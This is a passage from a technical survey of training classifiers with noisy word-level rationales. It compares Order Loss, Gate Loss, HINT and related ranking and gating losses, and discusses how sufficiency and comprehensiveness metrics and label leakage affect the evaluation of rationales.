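|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.698 |
| Positive gradients | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.704 |
| Target attribution of 1 | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.703 |
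| Base Loss | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.705 |
| Order Loss | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.715 |

Order Loss raised F1 by 1.1 points on the reviews and 1.7 points on ACE-2005, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for Base Loss. Its advantage over Base Loss was statistically significant on both tasks (p = 0.041 and 0.032).

The gains are consistent but small. On the reviews, the difference in accuracy between Order Loss and Base Loss is about 20 of the 1,821 test sentences. The p-values account for variation between runs, but not for how the results might change with different test sentences.

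### Evidence that unmarked words keep their influence

If Order Loss works as intended, useful unmarked words should keep more salience than under Base Loss. Huang and colleagues checked this by measuring the average salience of event arguments in ACE-2005. It settled at a high level under Order Loss and a low level under Base Loss.

This supports the explanation, but the plot includes only those two losses. Without a curve for the network trained on class labels alone, the comparison can't show whether Order Loss leaves the arguments' salience intact or reduces it less than Base Loss does. The entity types in the input may also have helped, because arguments are entities and the types marked which words were candidates.

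They then deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the marks in the rationales at random. Performance fell only slightly with Order Loss. It fell steadily with Base Loss, which at 30% had lost almost all of its small advantage over the network trained without rationales.

When a mark is deleted, Base Loss sets the word's target salience to zero, while Order Loss lets the word keep some salience as long as it doesn't outrank the remaining marks. That can still be a severe restriction. If the deleted mark is the true trigger in the five-mark example, each of the four false marks has to match a word with a salience of 0.6, and Order Loss jumps from zero to about 3.4. The trigger's salience would have to fall to 0.2 or less before the loss could return to zero.

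Randomly deleted marks are probably also easier for a model to handle than the gaps in a real word list. A trigger that loses its mark in one sentence may still have it in others, and the model can learn from those that the word matters. A list of emotional words, however, never marks "but". The test therefore shows that Order Loss tolerates randomly missing marks better than Base Loss does, but it is weaker evidence about words that a rule never marks.

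### Earlier ranking losses

The idea of ranking attributions instead of matching their values came from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used records of which parts of a blurred picture people had sharpened to answer a question. From these records they gave each object the model detected an importance score between 0 and 1. The model's scores were gradients, which have no upper or lower limit, so they compared the two sets of scores by rank.

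Their loss, HINT, finds every pair of objects that the model ranks in the wrong order and adds up the differences between the model's scores:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(j,i)\ \text{misranked}} \left| \alpha_j - \alpha_i \right|$$

Here α is the model's score, and object i should outrank object j. With the saliences and simple marks of the "Painful" sentence, two pairs are out of order. "But" outscores "Painful" by 0.20 and "rewarded" does so by 0.05, so the loss is 0.25. HINT therefore pushes down the scores of both PINs, whereas Order Loss pushes down only that of "but". HINT's advantage is that it can use graded importance scores. With the expert's grades, it would no longer require "Painful" to outrank either word.

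Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, loosened the condition for marks that may include irrelevant objects. They assumed only that at least one marked object is relevant, and required only the most influential marked object to outrank the unmarked ones. In the notation for words, the loss is

$$\min_{i:\,z_i=1} \sum_{j:\,z_j=0} \max(s_j - s_i,\, 0)$$

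For "Painful" the sum is 0.25, and for "riveting" it is zero. The loss takes the smaller value, so it applies no penalty and does not push "Painful" above "but". A model that followed the expert's grades would have no penalty either. Taking the smaller value removes the main flaw of Order Loss in sentences with at least one good mark. With only one mark, the two methods impose the same condition, so a single misleading word would still have to come first. Wu and Mooney tested their loss on images, not on word lists.

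Matching the nouns in each question and answer to objects in the picture marked the key objects without extra annotation. These automatic sets contained only 54% to 57% of the objects in the sets based on human explanations. On VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test, accuracy was 39.7% without marks, 48.5% with automatic marks and 49.5% with marks from written explanations. Both figures with marks include a second term that penalises wrong answers for relying on the key object. With the ranking term alone, accuracy was 47.8%.

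### Gains from random marks

Those gains are several times larger than the ones from Order Loss on text, but they don't show that the marks taught the model which image regions to use. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with human marks, with the human scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and with random scores.

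| Marks | HINT | Wu and Mooney's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marks were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss acted as a general handicap that made the network rely less on which answers were common in training. This helps on VQA-CP because the common answers change between training and testing. With human marks, HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. It also lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the data in which the common answers stay the same. A much simpler handicap, which pushed all the network's answers towards zero on 1% of the training examples, reached 48.9% on VQA-CP without any marks.

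The same explanation fits Order Loss less well, because Huang and colleagues tested on data from the same source as their training data, where a network can't gain by forgetting which labels are common. Still, a penalty can reduce over-fitting in other ways, and they didn't train Order Loss on randomly placed marks to rule this out. The deletion test doesn't rule it out either, because Order Loss would also lose little when marks are removed if their position had never mattered much. Stacey and colleagues did rule it out by shuffling the marks, but for a loss that matches attention values.

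### Ranking losses on transformers

The convolutional network in the Order Loss experiments is far weaker than the pretrained transformers that most text classifiers now use. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, BigBird-Base, on SST and reached 94.2% accuracy without rationales. The convolutional network reached 84.7% without them and 86.2% with Order Loss. Changing the model raised accuracy over six times as much as adding the loss, and a stronger model may already have learned much of what the rationales would add.

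Joshi and colleagues also tested Order Loss itself on BigBird-Base, comparing it with five losses that match values, including mean absolute error, the average distance between each word's score and its mark. They trained sentiment models on SST and tested them on Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. They also trained models on one dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on a different dataset, MNLI. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and F1 for MNLI, averaged over three runs.

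| Loss and attribution method | SST | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Order Loss, gradient times input | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Order Loss, attention | 94.9 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 50.7 |
| Mean absolute error, gradient times input | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Mean absolute error, attention | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |

None of the losses gave a significant gain on new data from the same source as the training data, where Huang and colleagues had found one. On out-of-domain data, the results for Order Loss depended on the task and the attribution method. With gradients, it had the highest score of all on MNLI but scored below the model without rationales on both sets of reviews. With attention weights, it scored above that model in every case.

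The drops on the reviews are uncertain because the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points on Yelp and 10.2 on the long film reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that Order Loss may be "too relaxed", since it is satisfied when marked words barely outrank the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because with gradients, Order Loss also had the best average on their functional tests, which use artificial sentences to check specific abilities such as handling negation.

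These experiments used rationales that people had marked example by example, so they don't test Order Loss on the faults it was designed for. Joshi and colleagues ran a separate comparison with marks from sentiment word lists, but left Order Loss out to save computation. Mean absolute error did about as well with the word lists as with human marks, scoring 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on the long film reviews with gradients. A strict loss can therefore work with distantly labelled rationales on some data. But on the functional tests, most models trained with word lists did worse than the model without rationales.

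The earlier ranking losses have shown little benefit on transformers for images. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, tested HINT and Wu and Mooney's looser constraint on LXMERT, a transformer that takes pictures and text, using computer-generated scenes with exact marks. Accuracy on out-of-domain questions was 73.8% without marks, 74.6% with HINT and 74.0% with Wu and Mooney's constraint, and neither gain was significant. Neither method gave a significant gain on an older network across three datasets either.

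*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) provides the closest test of how well ranking works with bad marks. The usual rule marks any detected object that overlaps a relevant one, and Reich and Schultz found that more than half of the objects it marks are irrelevant. They compared this rule with a stricter one that also checks what the object is. They also compared the ranking losses with a loss that makes attention weights proportional to the marks. The table shows the gains in percentage points for the older network, on out-of-domain questions for which the object detector had found every relevant object. Without marks, the network scored 62.5%.

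| Loss | Gain with overlap marks | Gain with checked marks |
|---|---|---|
| HINT | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Wu and Mooney's method | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Proportional attention | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The ranking losses were less sensitive to the quality of the marks, as their designers intended. But they gained much less from good marks and had no advantage with poor ones. On a small version of LXMERT, Wu and Mooney's method had almost no effect, and HINT reduced out-of-domain accuracy from 52.7% to 51.0%, even with checked marks.

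Some results published under the name HINT don't test ranking. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) implements HINT as the mean squared error between attributions and marks. Several recent studies that train text transformers on human rationales also match values. Eilertsen and colleagues use mean squared error, Kamp and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, and Muscato and colleagues try several losses of this type. None of these experiments directly compares Order Loss with value matching on marks from a word list, which is the comparison a developer with only a word list and a pretrained transformer would need.

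## Easing the pressure once labelled words carry enough weight

Order Loss lets unmarked words keep some salience, but it still requires an unhelpful marked word such as "Painful" to outrank "but". Huang and colleagues designed Gate Loss to handle these unhelpful marked words, which are called non-important rationales (NoIRs). It assumes that only some of the marked words should have high salience. Once the marked words together hold most of the salience in a sentence, the useful ones presumably already have high salience, and more training on the marks would mainly raise the salience of the NoIRs. Gate Loss therefore applies its penalty less often as the marked words' total salience rises.

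### A random switch for each sentence

Let M again be the combined salience of the k marked words. Each time a sentence comes up in training, the program draws a random number B, which is 1 with probability 1 − M and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L_{\text{gate}} = B\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}(s_i-1)^2, \qquad B\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1-M)$$

When B is 0, the model learns only from the sentence's class label in that step. In the partly trained model from the earlier sections, "Painful" has a salience of 0.10 and "riveting" has 0.40, so M is 0.50 and the penalty applies half the time. If training raised M to 0.90, the penalty would apply one time in ten. At the start of training, with salience spread evenly over the sentence's 24 words, M would be about 0.08 and the penalty would apply 92% of the time.

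Huang and colleagues describe this as an early-stop mechanism. Strictly, the penalty only becomes rarer, and it never ends unless M reaches 1.

The formula also differs from Base Loss in its target, which is 1 for every marked word instead of 1/k. Two words can't both reach it. Splitting the sum in the same way as Base Loss shows what the new target does:

$$\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}(s_i-1)^2 = \frac{(k-M)^2}{k} + \sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\left(s_i-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2$$

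The sum on the right, which penalises differences among the marked words, is the same as in Base Loss. For "Painful" and "riveting", it is 0.045 in both. Without the switch, the loss would still be lowest when every marked word has a salience of 1/k, although its minimum for two words would be 0.5 instead of zero. The new target therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for unequal shares, and Gate Loss protects a strong clue only by applying that penalty less often.

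In the 20-word sentence with five marked words, the true trigger has a salience of 0.6 and the four false marks have 0.05 each, so M is 0.8. The penalty for unequal shares is 0.24 under either loss, but Gate Loss applies it only one time in five, which lowers its average to about 0.05.

The other part of the formula, (k − M)²/k, affects unmarked words. Under Base Loss, the pull towards the marked words fades as M approaches 1, but with a target of 1 per word it stays strong. In the five-mark example, it is 21 times as strong as under Base Loss whenever the switch is on, and about four times as strong on average. At the same λ, the printed formula would therefore penalise missed evidence (PINs) more than Base Loss does.

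Huang and colleagues may not have trained with that target. They describe Gate Loss as Base Loss with a gate added, which suggests a target of 1/k. In that case, the gate would also reduce the pressure on unmarked words. With a single marked word, the two targets are the same.

### Results on reviews and events

Huang and colleagues tested Gate Loss with the same network and rationales as Order Loss, and also tried the two together. The combined loss puts the random switch in front of Order Loss:

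$$L_{\text{gate+order}} = B\, L_{\text{order}}$$

| Training | SST accuracy | SST F1 | ACE-2005 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Loss | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.705 |
| Gate Loss | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.714 |
| Order Loss | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.715 |
| Gate and Order | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.726 |

On the film reviews, Gate Loss did no better than Base Loss. In 76.7% of the sentences with any marked words, only one word is marked, so the gate has no differences among marked words to preserve.

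ACE-2005 has more marked words per sentence, many of them marked wrongly. Here Gate Loss raised F1 by 0.9 points over Base Loss, which is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.044).

The combination scored 2.8 points above the network trained without rationales, compared with 1.6 for Gate Loss alone and 1.7 for Order Loss alone. The earlier example with an event argument suggests why the two work well together. In that example, Order Loss is 1 because it pushes the four false marks above the argument. Since the marked words already hold 0.8 of the salience, the switch reduces this penalty to an average of 0.2.

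To check that the gate worked as intended, Huang and colleagues compared the average salience of the true triggers with that of all marked words. Under Gate Loss, the triggers' salience stayed high, fairly stable and above the average for all marked words, whereas under Base Loss that gap mostly disappeared. The average for all marked words was also lower under Gate Loss than under Base Loss, so more of the salience remained on unmarked words. That would be surprising with a target of 1 per word, unless λ was much smaller. This is another reason to think that the experiments used 1/k.

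They also tested Gate Loss by marking random extra words in the ACE-2005 sentences, at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. At 15%, Gate Loss lost only 0.6 points of F1 and was still about a point above the network trained without rationales. Base Loss fell below that network before the rate reached 10%.

Part of this robustness is automatic, because every extra marked word adds its salience to M and so the switch is off more often. If salience is spread evenly over a 20-word sentence, M is 0.25 with five marked words and 0.5 with ten. If a rule marked every word, M would be 1 and Gate Loss would never apply, but Base Loss would push all the words towards equal shares.

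As in the deletion test, random errors are probably easier to handle than those of a rule, which marks "fired" every time it appears.

These results come from the same small network, and Joshi and colleagues did not test a gated loss on their transformer.

### Soft gates and fixed thresholds

Huang and colleagues tried two alternatives to a random switch for easing the penalty as M rises, both on ACE-2005. One applies the full penalty while M is at or below a fixed threshold and removes it above that. The other, the soft gate, multiplies the penalty by a weight that changes smoothly with M.

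| Gate | ACE-2005 F1 |
|---|---|
| None (Base Loss) | 0.704 |
| Soft gate | 0.707 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.709 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.711 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.698 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 0.699 |
| Random switch | 0.715 |

The figures for Base Loss and the random switch each differ by 0.001 from those in the main results. The network trained without rationales scored 0.698, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 removed almost all the benefit of the marks. These thresholds probably end the penalty too soon. In a 20-word sentence with five marks, M starts at about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 would end the penalty after M had risen by only 0.05.

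The random switch had the highest score, but its lead over the best threshold was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.006 across five runs. Its practical advantage is that developers don't have to choose a threshold. A poorly chosen threshold lowered the score by more than a point, and finding a good one takes extra training runs.

The formula for the soft gate seems to contain an error. The printed weight is M itself, which *increases* the penalty as the marked words gain salience:

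$$L_{\text{soft}} = M\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}(s_i-1)^2$$

For the "Painful" sentence, the weight would be 0.5 now and 0.9 once M reached 0.9. Because the weight depends on the saliences, training could also reduce the loss by shrinking the weight. For two marked words with equal saliences, the loss is 0.56 at M = 0.5, 0.50 at M = 1 and zero at M = 0. A model that started with little salience on the marked words could therefore lower its loss by reducing that salience to zero.

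The soft gate scored slightly above Base Loss, which would be unexpected if training taught the model to ignore useful marks, so the intended weight was probably 1 − M. The random switch avoids the problem because B is fixed at 0 or 1 when the program computes the gradient, so training can't lower the loss by changing the odds.

### Where the gate fails

The gate depends only on the total salience of the marked words, so it gives no protection when most of that salience is on the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "Painful" a salience of 0.8 and "riveting" 0.1. M is 0.9 and the penalty applies one time in ten, as it would if the two values were reversed. Base Loss would help this model by lowering "Painful" and raising "riveting", but because the penalty rarely applies, the correction has to come almost entirely from the classification loss.

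The opposite problem arises when the model is right to ignore the marked words. If the only marked word in a sentence about pottery is "fired", a good event detector might give it a salience of 0.05, so the penalty would apply 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating training on sentences whose marked words have little salience. This is useful if the model hasn't learned those words yet, but harmful if it has learned to disregard them, and M is low in both cases.

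Missing evidence keeps the gate open for the same reason. If a model's saliences were proportional to the expert's grades, "Painful" and "riveting" would have a combined salience of only 0.34, because most of the evidence is in words missing from the list. The penalty would then apply about two times in three, even though the model needs no correction.

*What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses a different kind of gate, weighting each rationale by whether the model predicts the right label from the marked words alone.

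### Changing λ during training

Gate Loss eases the pressure on one sentence at a time. Reducing λ for all sentences as training goes on is simpler. Huang and colleagues compared their gate only with other gates, so it isn't clear whether the extra precision is worth having.

The best-documented schedule comes from machine translation. An alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it came from, so it works like a rationale for that word. In *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) used alignments that came from an older statistical program and that nobody had checked by hand. They penalised their network when its attention weights differed from these alignments. In one version, they gave the penalty a high weight at first, cut that weight by 10% after every epoch (a full pass through the data), and eventually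 removed the penalty.

Decaying the weight helped with German-to-English talks but not with English-to-French product titles. On the titles, it gave a BLEU score of 20.5 (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100). Four runs with constant weights scored between 20.2 and 20.9, and the network without alignments scored 18.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network could learn the alignments in the talks more easily by itself, whereas the titles were harder and still needed guidance.

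Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, used the same rate of decay in a French and English system trained on 5 million sentences. For the first five epochs, alignments gave a large boost with or without decay. After that, the run with decay improved more slowly than the one without. A power cut ended the experiment before they could compare the final systems.

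How fast λ should fall depends on how quickly the classification loss's influence fades. In the earlier calculation for "Painful", a tenfold drop in λ would exactly offset a tenfold drop in the classification loss's resistance. If λ fell by 10% per epoch, that drop would take 22 epochs, which may be too slow for a small classifier that fits its training labels within a few epochs.

Cutting the weight too early can also make results worse. *TextTeacher* (2026) uses text to guide an image classifier, through a loss that is related to an explanation loss but doesn't use rationales. Over 100 epochs, schedules that kept the weight high early, including a constant weight, worked best. A linear schedule that quickly reduced the weight did worse.

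Some developers do the reverse and start with no explanation loss. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) keeps λ at zero for five epochs, while most of the network is frozen and its activations aren't yet very informative, then raises it to 0.5 over the next three. *Learning To Focus* (2026), on medical images, also trains on the class labels alone before gradually introducing the penalty. Gate Loss has no such delay, and its penalty applies most often at the start, when the model's saliences are least informative.

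A rising schedule makes sense when the annotations are accurate, and both of these methods use masks that outline the relevant area. With a word list, a rising schedule would apply the most pressure late in training, when the classification loss is least able to counteract the list's errors.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training, or go back to an earlier version of the model, when performance on held-out data gets worse. This method, called early stopping, works well against wrong class labels. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) calls it one of the strongest baselines for that problem and reports that most methods did significantly worse without it. The held-out data had the same kind of label errors as the training set, so the method doesn't require a clean sample.

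Dembinsky and colleagues choose the model version with the lowest total loss on held-out data, including the weighted explanation loss. This is reasonable for their exact object masks. If the rationales came from a word list, the same method would favour models that had copied the list's errors. Scoring models only on the class labels avoids this.

Even then, early stopping is crude because it ends training on the class labels and the marks at the same time and treats every sentence alike. If classification peaks after the true triggers have begun to lose salience, developers have to give up some of one or the other. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, faced a similar choice with image classifiers, because the version with the best classification score could be much worse at locating objects. They kept every version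 that no other version beat on all their measures.

### Dropping the equal-shares target

The gate would have less to do if the explanation loss didn't require equal shares in the first place. Rao and colleagues proposed such a loss for images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Their Energy loss is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes, with a minus sign so that training increases it. In the notation for words, it is simply

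$$L_{\text{energy}} = -M$$

The loss for the "Painful" sentence is −0.50 no matter how the two marked words divide that salience, so a strong clue can remain more salient than the other marked word without any switch.

Rao and colleagues tested this by enlarging the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, which adds background to the marked area much as a careless rule adds unhelpful words. Models trained with the Energy loss located the objects almost as well as before, but models trained with a loss that aims for uniform attribution across the box became markedly worse at it.

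Enlarging a box never leaves out part of the object, so the test doesn't cover missing evidence. When evidence is missing, the Energy loss has the same weakness as Base Loss, because M reaches 1 only when unmarked words have no salience. It would prevent "riveting" from losing salience to "Painful", but it would not prevent the word "but" from losing salience to either of them.

### Graded marks

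Marks can also show degrees of importance, as the expert's grades do in the "Painful" sentence. When several people have highlighted the same text, their agreement provides a rough grade. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, average the annotators' marks for each word and convert the averages mᵢ into targets that sum to 1:

$$t_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the targets are weighted towards the highlighted words, and Mathew and colleagues tune it on validation data. Suppose all three annotators chose one word in a 20-word post, two chose another, one chose a third, and nobody chose the rest.

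| Chosen by | Target at τ = 1 | Target at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Two annotators | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One annotator | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nobody (all 17 words together) | 0.74 | 0.09 |

At the higher temperature, the targets barely distinguish between the words. At the lower one, they give most of the salience to the word that everyone chose and a little to words that nobody chose. Graded marks can therefore reduce both faults, but they measure how many people chose a word, not how much it matters.

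Graded marks have not clearly improved classification. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to match their attention to the words that annotators had marked in English and Portuguese posts. With the majority's marks, F1 was 0.682 in English and 0.906 in Portuguese. With graded marks, it was 0.673 or 0.678 in English and 0.896 or 0.909 in Portuguese, depending on the loss. The graded runs also used graded class labels, and each configuration had a single random seed, so differences this small mean little. Training on randomly chosen words gave an F1 of 0.904 in Portuguese, which suggests that the position of the marks hardly mattered there.

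A word list has no annotator votes to turn into grades. If it gave each word a fixed strength, "Painful" would get a high grade in every review, including this one. Better grades have to come from the context. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) trains a separate model to turn human highlights into attention targets, then uses that model to supervise new tasks with few labelled examples.

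*X-MuTeST* (2026) also takes its later targets from a model. It first trains a hate-speech classifier's attention on human marks, weighting the explanation loss at 0.3 and the classification loss at 0.7. It then replaces the human marks with the words its own explanation method scores highest. The classifier no longer trains on errors in the original marks, but if it has already learned to rely on the wrong words, the new targets can reinforce that mistake.

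## Measuring which labelling errors do most harm

Gate Loss and Order Loss limit the damage from bad marks, but developers can also influence which errors the marks contain. A longer word list misses less evidence but marks more unhelpful words, so developers choosing its length need to know which error does more harm. Researchers usually study this by giving a model only the marked words and checking whether it still predicts the right label.

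### Predicting from the marked words alone

The sufficiency score defined earlier, f(x) − f(r), is the confidence that a model loses when it receives only the marked words. *What to Learn, and How*, by Carton, Kanoria and Tan, uses a simpler measure, sufficiency-accuracy, which is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly from the marked words. A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. If its confidence in the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the score is a poor 0.35, but the prediction is still right. With two classes, a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 gives a score of only 0.04 but makes the prediction wrong.

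Neither measure shows whether the marks missed other evidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, therefore pair sufficiency with comprehensiveness, which records what happens when the marked words are the ones missing:

$$\text{comp}(x) = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

A high score means that the model depended on the marked words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe an online comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator had highlighted. The highlighted insult was enough to identify the comment as an attack, but deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

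They applied both measures to human rationales from six datasets, and the rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six, sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa, the transformer that was their most accurate model, than for much simpler classifiers.

Scores can also be misleadingly good. In the dataset of online attacks, annotators highlighted only attacks, so harmless comments had few marks or none. The model leaned towards "no attack" even when it received no text at all, which made an empty rationale look almost perfect. Carton, Rathore and Tan correct for this by comparing the rationale with an empty text ∅:

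$$1 - \frac{f(x) - f(r)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 with the full comment, 0.87 with only the marked words and 0.85 with no text. The full comment adds 0.10 to the model's confidence and the marked words add 0.02, so the corrected score is 0.2 out of 1, even though the loss from using only the marked words is just 0.08.

### Cut-up text is unlike the training data

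A model trained only on whole texts may fail when given a rationale alone, even one that contains all the evidence, because its training included no texts with most of the words missing. The rationale then scores lower on the test than it should.

In one of Carton, Rathore and Tan's examples, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. Annotators marked those two words, and a person could spot the contradiction from them alone. Given only those words, the model lost almost all its confidence. This may be because the two-word input was too strange or because the model had never learned that sitting rules out lying down, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

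*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which developers train a model on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then test it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance and design choices, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

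The way researchers remove words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues used five methods to remove up to 80% of the words at random from film reviews and sentence pairs. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask symbol or stopped the model from attending to them. Setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol, and deleting the words lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention.

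Carton, Kanoria and Tan, by contrast, got better results from deleting words than from masking them. The texts they used may explain part of the difference. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a text averages 336 words, of which annotators marked 52, always in whole sentences. Deleting the rest leaves a short, readable passage, while masking it leaves 52 words among 284 mask symbols.

Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of the words removed at random. Training on these copies raised accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between most removal methods. It lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

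Cut-up text can also make a rationale look better than it is if the rationale was chosen for its score. Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for the ones with the best sufficiency. The sets they found made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full sentence pair did. When they ran the same search on a model trained with cut-up texts, the model's confidence was about 15 points lower than for the full pair. Much of the apparent success on the ordinary model came from its erratic response to cut-up text.

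Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this weakness by adding a detector that recognised cut-up inputs and returned whatever confidence would score best, while leaving predictions for full texts unchanged. On film reviews, randomly chosen words then scored 0.77 out of 1 for sufficiency and comprehensiveness combined, while the best real attribution method scored 0.37 without the detector. Sufficiency is therefore safer as a check on existing marks than as a target for producing new ones.

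### Marks that give away the label

Retraining a model on rationales prepares it for short inputs, but it can also inflate the rationales' test results, because the choice of which words to mark may reveal the label regardless of what the words mean. Researchers call this label leakage.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained one model to select a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit and another to predict the digit from that pixel. The second model was right 96% of the time. One pixel isn't normally enough to identify a digit, but the first model identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected.

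Human annotators can leak the label by following instructions. E-SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). DeYoung and colleagues describe its rules for highlighting:

| Label | Words the annotator had to mark |
|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one in the first sentence |
| Contradiction | at least one in each sentence |
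| Neutral | words in the second sentence only |

A model given only the positions of the marks can therefore recognise every neutral pair. If the three labels are equally common and the model guesses between the other two labels for the remaining pairs, it will be right two thirds of the time.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan compared a BERT model trained on full texts with one that also trained on the human rationales. Given only the rationales from E-SNLI, the first model was 73.9% accurate, well below its 89.7% on full texts. The second was nearly 100% accurate, which they attributed to leakage.

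To avoid this, Jethani and colleagues test rationales with a separate model trained on randomly chosen parts of the input. Because the choice is random, the model can't learn to infer the label from which parts were chosen. Hase and colleagues get the same protection by removing random words. But this protection is incomplete. Hsia and colleagues constructed rationales that encode the label and still get the best possible scores from such a model.

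*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the selection can mislead even without a code. Someone who knows which class they are explaining can leave out the evidence against it, which makes that class look more likely than it is. An annotator who knows that the "Painful" review is positive might not mark "Painful". A word list marks the word whatever the label is, so the list is less prone to this bias.

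Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that the true value of a rationale lies between the results for the two models. If so, rationales could help a lot on MultiRC, where both models do better with rationales than with the full text. They could help a little on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. On E-SNLI, the two estimates are too far apart to support a conclusion.

### Dropping and adding words

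Carton, Kanoria and Tan damaged the human rationales in a controlled way to compare the two kinds of labelling error. They used the BERT model trained only on full texts. On MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, the model's accuracy was 74% when given the human rationales and 68% when given the full text.

Dropping N% of the marked words lowers recall, the share of the original marks that remain, to (100 − N)%. Adding irrelevant words equal to N% of the rationale's length lowers precision, the share of marked words that belong in the rationale, to 100/(100 + N). For example, doubling the rationale's length with irrelevant words lowers precision to 50%.

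The rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of the marked words were removed, or 21 of the 52 in an average rationale. Adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect.

The design of the test explains part of this difference. Adding enough words would restore the full text and return accuracy to 68%, while dropping enough words would leave no evidence. The harm from added words is therefore limited in a way that the harm from dropped words isn't.

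Accuracy was more sensitive to omissions on the other two datasets. Even for FEVER rationales that had led to a correct prediction, removing about 10% of the rationale text brought accuracy below the full-text level. On E-SNLI, removing only 3% or 4% was enough. Adding text to the rationales did little harm on either dataset, and slightly improved accuracy on E-SNLI.

When they repeated the test with the model that had also trained on rationales, omissions still did more harm than added words on MultiRC and FEVER, but added words now did more harm on E-SNLI. Label leakage could explain the reversal. If the model has learned that a pair with no marks in the first sentence is neutral, a single false mark there removes the cue it uses to recognise neutral pairs.

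Carton, Rathore and Tan dropped random words from human rationales and measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In film reviews and online attacks, sufficiency fell slowly because the marked words repeated much of the same evidence. In MultiRC and E-SNLI it fell quickly because the marked words made sense only in combination. A missing mark should therefore matter most when the answer depends on combining two sentences.

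### Rationales that seem to do harm

Carton, Kanoria and Tan also divided the MultiRC rationales into those from which BERT predicted the right label and those from which it predicted the wrong one. They say the second group sometimes sabotages the model, because accuracy on those examples was 27% with the full text and 0% with the rationale.

The zero was inevitable because the group contains exactly the examples that the model got wrong from the rationale. The full-text accuracy of the other group follows from the overall figures.

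| Group | Share of examples | Accuracy from full text | Accuracy from rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the rationale | 74% | about 82% | 100% |
| Wrong from the rationale | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 74% |

The rationales corrected wrong answers on about 13 of every 100 examples and made right answers wrong on 7. Some of those 7 rationales may be bad, but any change to the input will make some right answers wrong.

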